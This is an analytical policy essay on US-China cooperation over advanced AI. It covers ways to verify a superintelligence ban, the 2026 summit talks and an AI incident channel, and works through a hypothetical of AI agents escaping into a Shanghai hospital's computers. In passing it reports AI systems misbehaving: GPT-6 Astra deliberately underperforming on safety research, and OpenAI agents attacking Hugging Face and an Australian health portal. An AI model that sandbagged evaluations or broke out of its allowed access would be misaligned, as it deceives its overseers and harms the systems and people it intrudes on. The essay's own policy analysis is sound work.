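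Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general, but they are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence. The largest training projects would look different from most civilian AI, and no army would yet depend on superintelligence because it would not exist. States could also keep those projects away from the computers that run military AI. In the example, if this separation reduced the harm from exposure to 25*p* again, the upper limit would rise from 50% to 80% and an agreement would again be possible. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

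### Counting chips and finding data centres

Methods of verification differ in what they could catch and in how ready they are.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | New chips that never reach a registered data centre | Chips that owners hid before tracking began | Technically feasible, but only as part of an agreement |
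| Satellite images | Data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Works now, without the other state's permission |
| Inspections on site | Undeclared equipment or activity during a visit | Activity between visits | Ready, if the host agrees |
| Records of network traffic | Undeclared computing at a site inspectors know about | Sites they do not know about | Research |
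| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities in the models tested | Secret models and hidden abilities | The United States expects to exchange methods with China |

Chips are a natural place to start verification because few companies can make them. Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre they supervise, and that governments could halt production in the worst case.

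Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI identified data centres holding 15% of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites.

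Export officials could test some of the necessary checks now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers several, including video inspections of data centres and requests for users to return chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly passed the chips on would struggle to comply. But checks on American exports reveal little about chips that China makes itself. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own.

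Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers much like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

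A state could hide a data centre better if it tried to. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a secret site with 10,000 chips would pass 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month but need about eight years to pass 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellites might therefore be good enough to enforce a high limit. But as algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power.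 The limit would then have to fall, and smaller secret sites would begin to matter.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what it is computing. Site visits are possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same study cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The researchers who devised the scale say its top level, which combines surprise inspections, tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

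Newer methods try to check the work without reading it. In the one that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes, inspectors monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world:

1. They record a hash of all traffic, with the time. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal what the data are.
2. The operator declares what its computers have been doing.
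3. If the inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes.

An operator could not easily invent a harmless history afterwards, because it would not match the hashes. Most of the data stay private, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. But inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed, which is difficult because civilian and military AI look alike.

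It is much easier to verify that a data centre is off than to verify what it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten would use shutdowns as a last resort when inspectors cannot tell whether the work is harmless. A temporary pause at particular sites may therefore be easier to check than a promise to use them only for permitted work. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest part politically.

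Evaluations come closer to what a rival wants to know, because they measure what a model can do. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan for the US and China to share testing methods. Sharing methods would help each side understand the other's results but would not oblige either to share them. Even if they did share results, each side could still wonder whether the other had secret models and whether the tested models had done their best. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not do its best on some safety research. A government may also be reluctant to show a rival how good its models are at cyberattacks.

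### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The promise was narrow enough that either country could keep it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise its leaders.

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but Associated Press found little progress by mid-September. Bessent did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington would lose interest in talks if China caught up.

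In September the Chinese and US governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November, set up a channel for AI incidents, and conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred term for AI, but its account otherwise largely matched China's.

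Chinese and US accounts of what Trump and Xi said about AI differed after the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

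The difference could cause a dispute if, for example, a Chinese drone swarm attacked a ship without a human order. Washington might treat this as a broken promise, while Beijing denied having made one. Even under Bessent's version, neither government has explained how the agreement would work (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They have not publicly defined a major action, or said whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

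Trump's position was also unclear. He told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo says Beijing sees American officials fighting among themselves and does not know whom it can talk to. New American limits on China's access to chips also took effect on the day the presidents met.

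### Whether a channel needs trust

A week before Xi's visit, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued against AI agreements with China. He said the United States could verify Soviet promises during the Cold War, but with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

He is largely right about a general slowdown, because no existing method could show that every Chinese laboratory had stopped looking for better algorithms, or rule out a hidden data centre. He goes too far if he means that nothing is verifiable, because satellites can already find large data centres. A state in a trust dilemma also needs only enough confidence to pass its threshold. Katzke and Futerman add that inspections matter most at the start, because trust should grow as each side sees the other comply. That is less reassuring if a hostile state would comply for years while waiting for a decisive advantage.

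Zhang and Du think Sacks's objection does not apply to narrower cooperation. They argue that the United States would benefit from stopping an AI cyberattack before it spreads through shared software and third countries, and that it need not trust China, share its best models or slow down to do so. China has the same interest. Lonergan likewise treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and non-binding, and leave each country free to build whatever AI it likes. They aim to make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation.

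This argument is convincing for warnings that help both sides. If American AI agents are running out of control on Chinese computers, Washington has its own reasons to warn China, which might otherwise think Washington had ordered an attack. But a government may also want to hide an embarrassing failure or an impressive capability. The two sides can therefore open a channel without trusting each other, but how much each believes the other's messages will still depend on what it can check.

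China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A channel that either side can close in protest may be shut when they need it most. The AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff ran it and both governments promised to keep it open during political disputes.

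### A hypothetical incident notice

Public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Suppose an American company is testing a swarm of AI agents, and some escape into the computers of a hospital group in Shanghai.

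The company has to report first. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In September, a social media account linked to Chinese state media demanded that the United States first show that its safety rules bind its own companies. But a reporting duty does not help if the company has not noticed the escape, as OpenAI had not when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The hospital should therefore be able to report too, and Beijing should be able to send Washington a question without waiting for a warning.

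American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on to Beijing. Triolo suggests that unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Washington might then wait until the hospital's systems failed, whereas Triolo's threshold would have it warn Beijing as soon as it learned that the agents had got in. The lower threshold gives the victim time to act, but produces more notices and reveals more about each country's AI. As a compromise, technical staff could exchange brief notices of any break-in, with senior officials stepping in only when there is serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says leaders should hear quickly about anything that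 affects the control of nuclear weapons.

A useful first notice would name the developer, list the internet addresses the agents were using, and say when they escaped and how to block them. China could check much of this itself by comparing the addresses and times with the hospital's records, and by seeing whether the intrusion stopped when the company said it had shut the agents down. It could not directly check whether an American official had ordered the attack. The company could help by sending hashes of its activity logs with the first notice and showing the logs to investigators later. This would prove that nobody had altered the logs since the notice, but not that they were accurate when the hashes were made.

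The notice would be some evidence that Washington did not order the attack, because it would give China the means to end it, and a government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to do that. Suppose China initially puts the chance that Washington ordered the attack at 50%, and assumes that a government would send a prompt notice 10% of the time if it had ordered the attack and 80% of the time if it had not. A prompt notice would then lower China's estimate to about 11%.

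If no notice arrives, China's estimate rises to 82%, above the 75% at which a victim should retaliate in the earlier example. Silence is evidence of guilt only because the channel exists. Yet the company might simply not have noticed the escape, or an official might have been slow to approve the message. If China understood that innocent governments send a prompt notice only 30% of the time, silence would raise its estimate to just 56%. The two governments should therefore not promise a deadline they will often miss. They could allow a short preliminary notice that says only that they are investigating.

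A late notice is also less believable. By then the agents may have copied everything a spy would want, so even a government that had ordered the attack would lose little by helping to end it.

A false notice could hide a deliberate attack or trick the hospital into disconnecting systems it needed. It would also make later warnings less credible. If China came to think that a guilty government would send a notice 60% of the time, a prompt notice would lower its estimate of the sender's guilt only to 43%. An honest sender also worries that the recipient will use the details against it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The first notice should therefore explain how to block the agents without describing other weaknesses they have found.

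A notice between two governments also doesn't reach other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. If agents escaped through a third country's computers, that country might be the first to notice them and have no agreed way to tell either government. Sharing notices more widely would help, but each additional recipient would make the information harder to protect.
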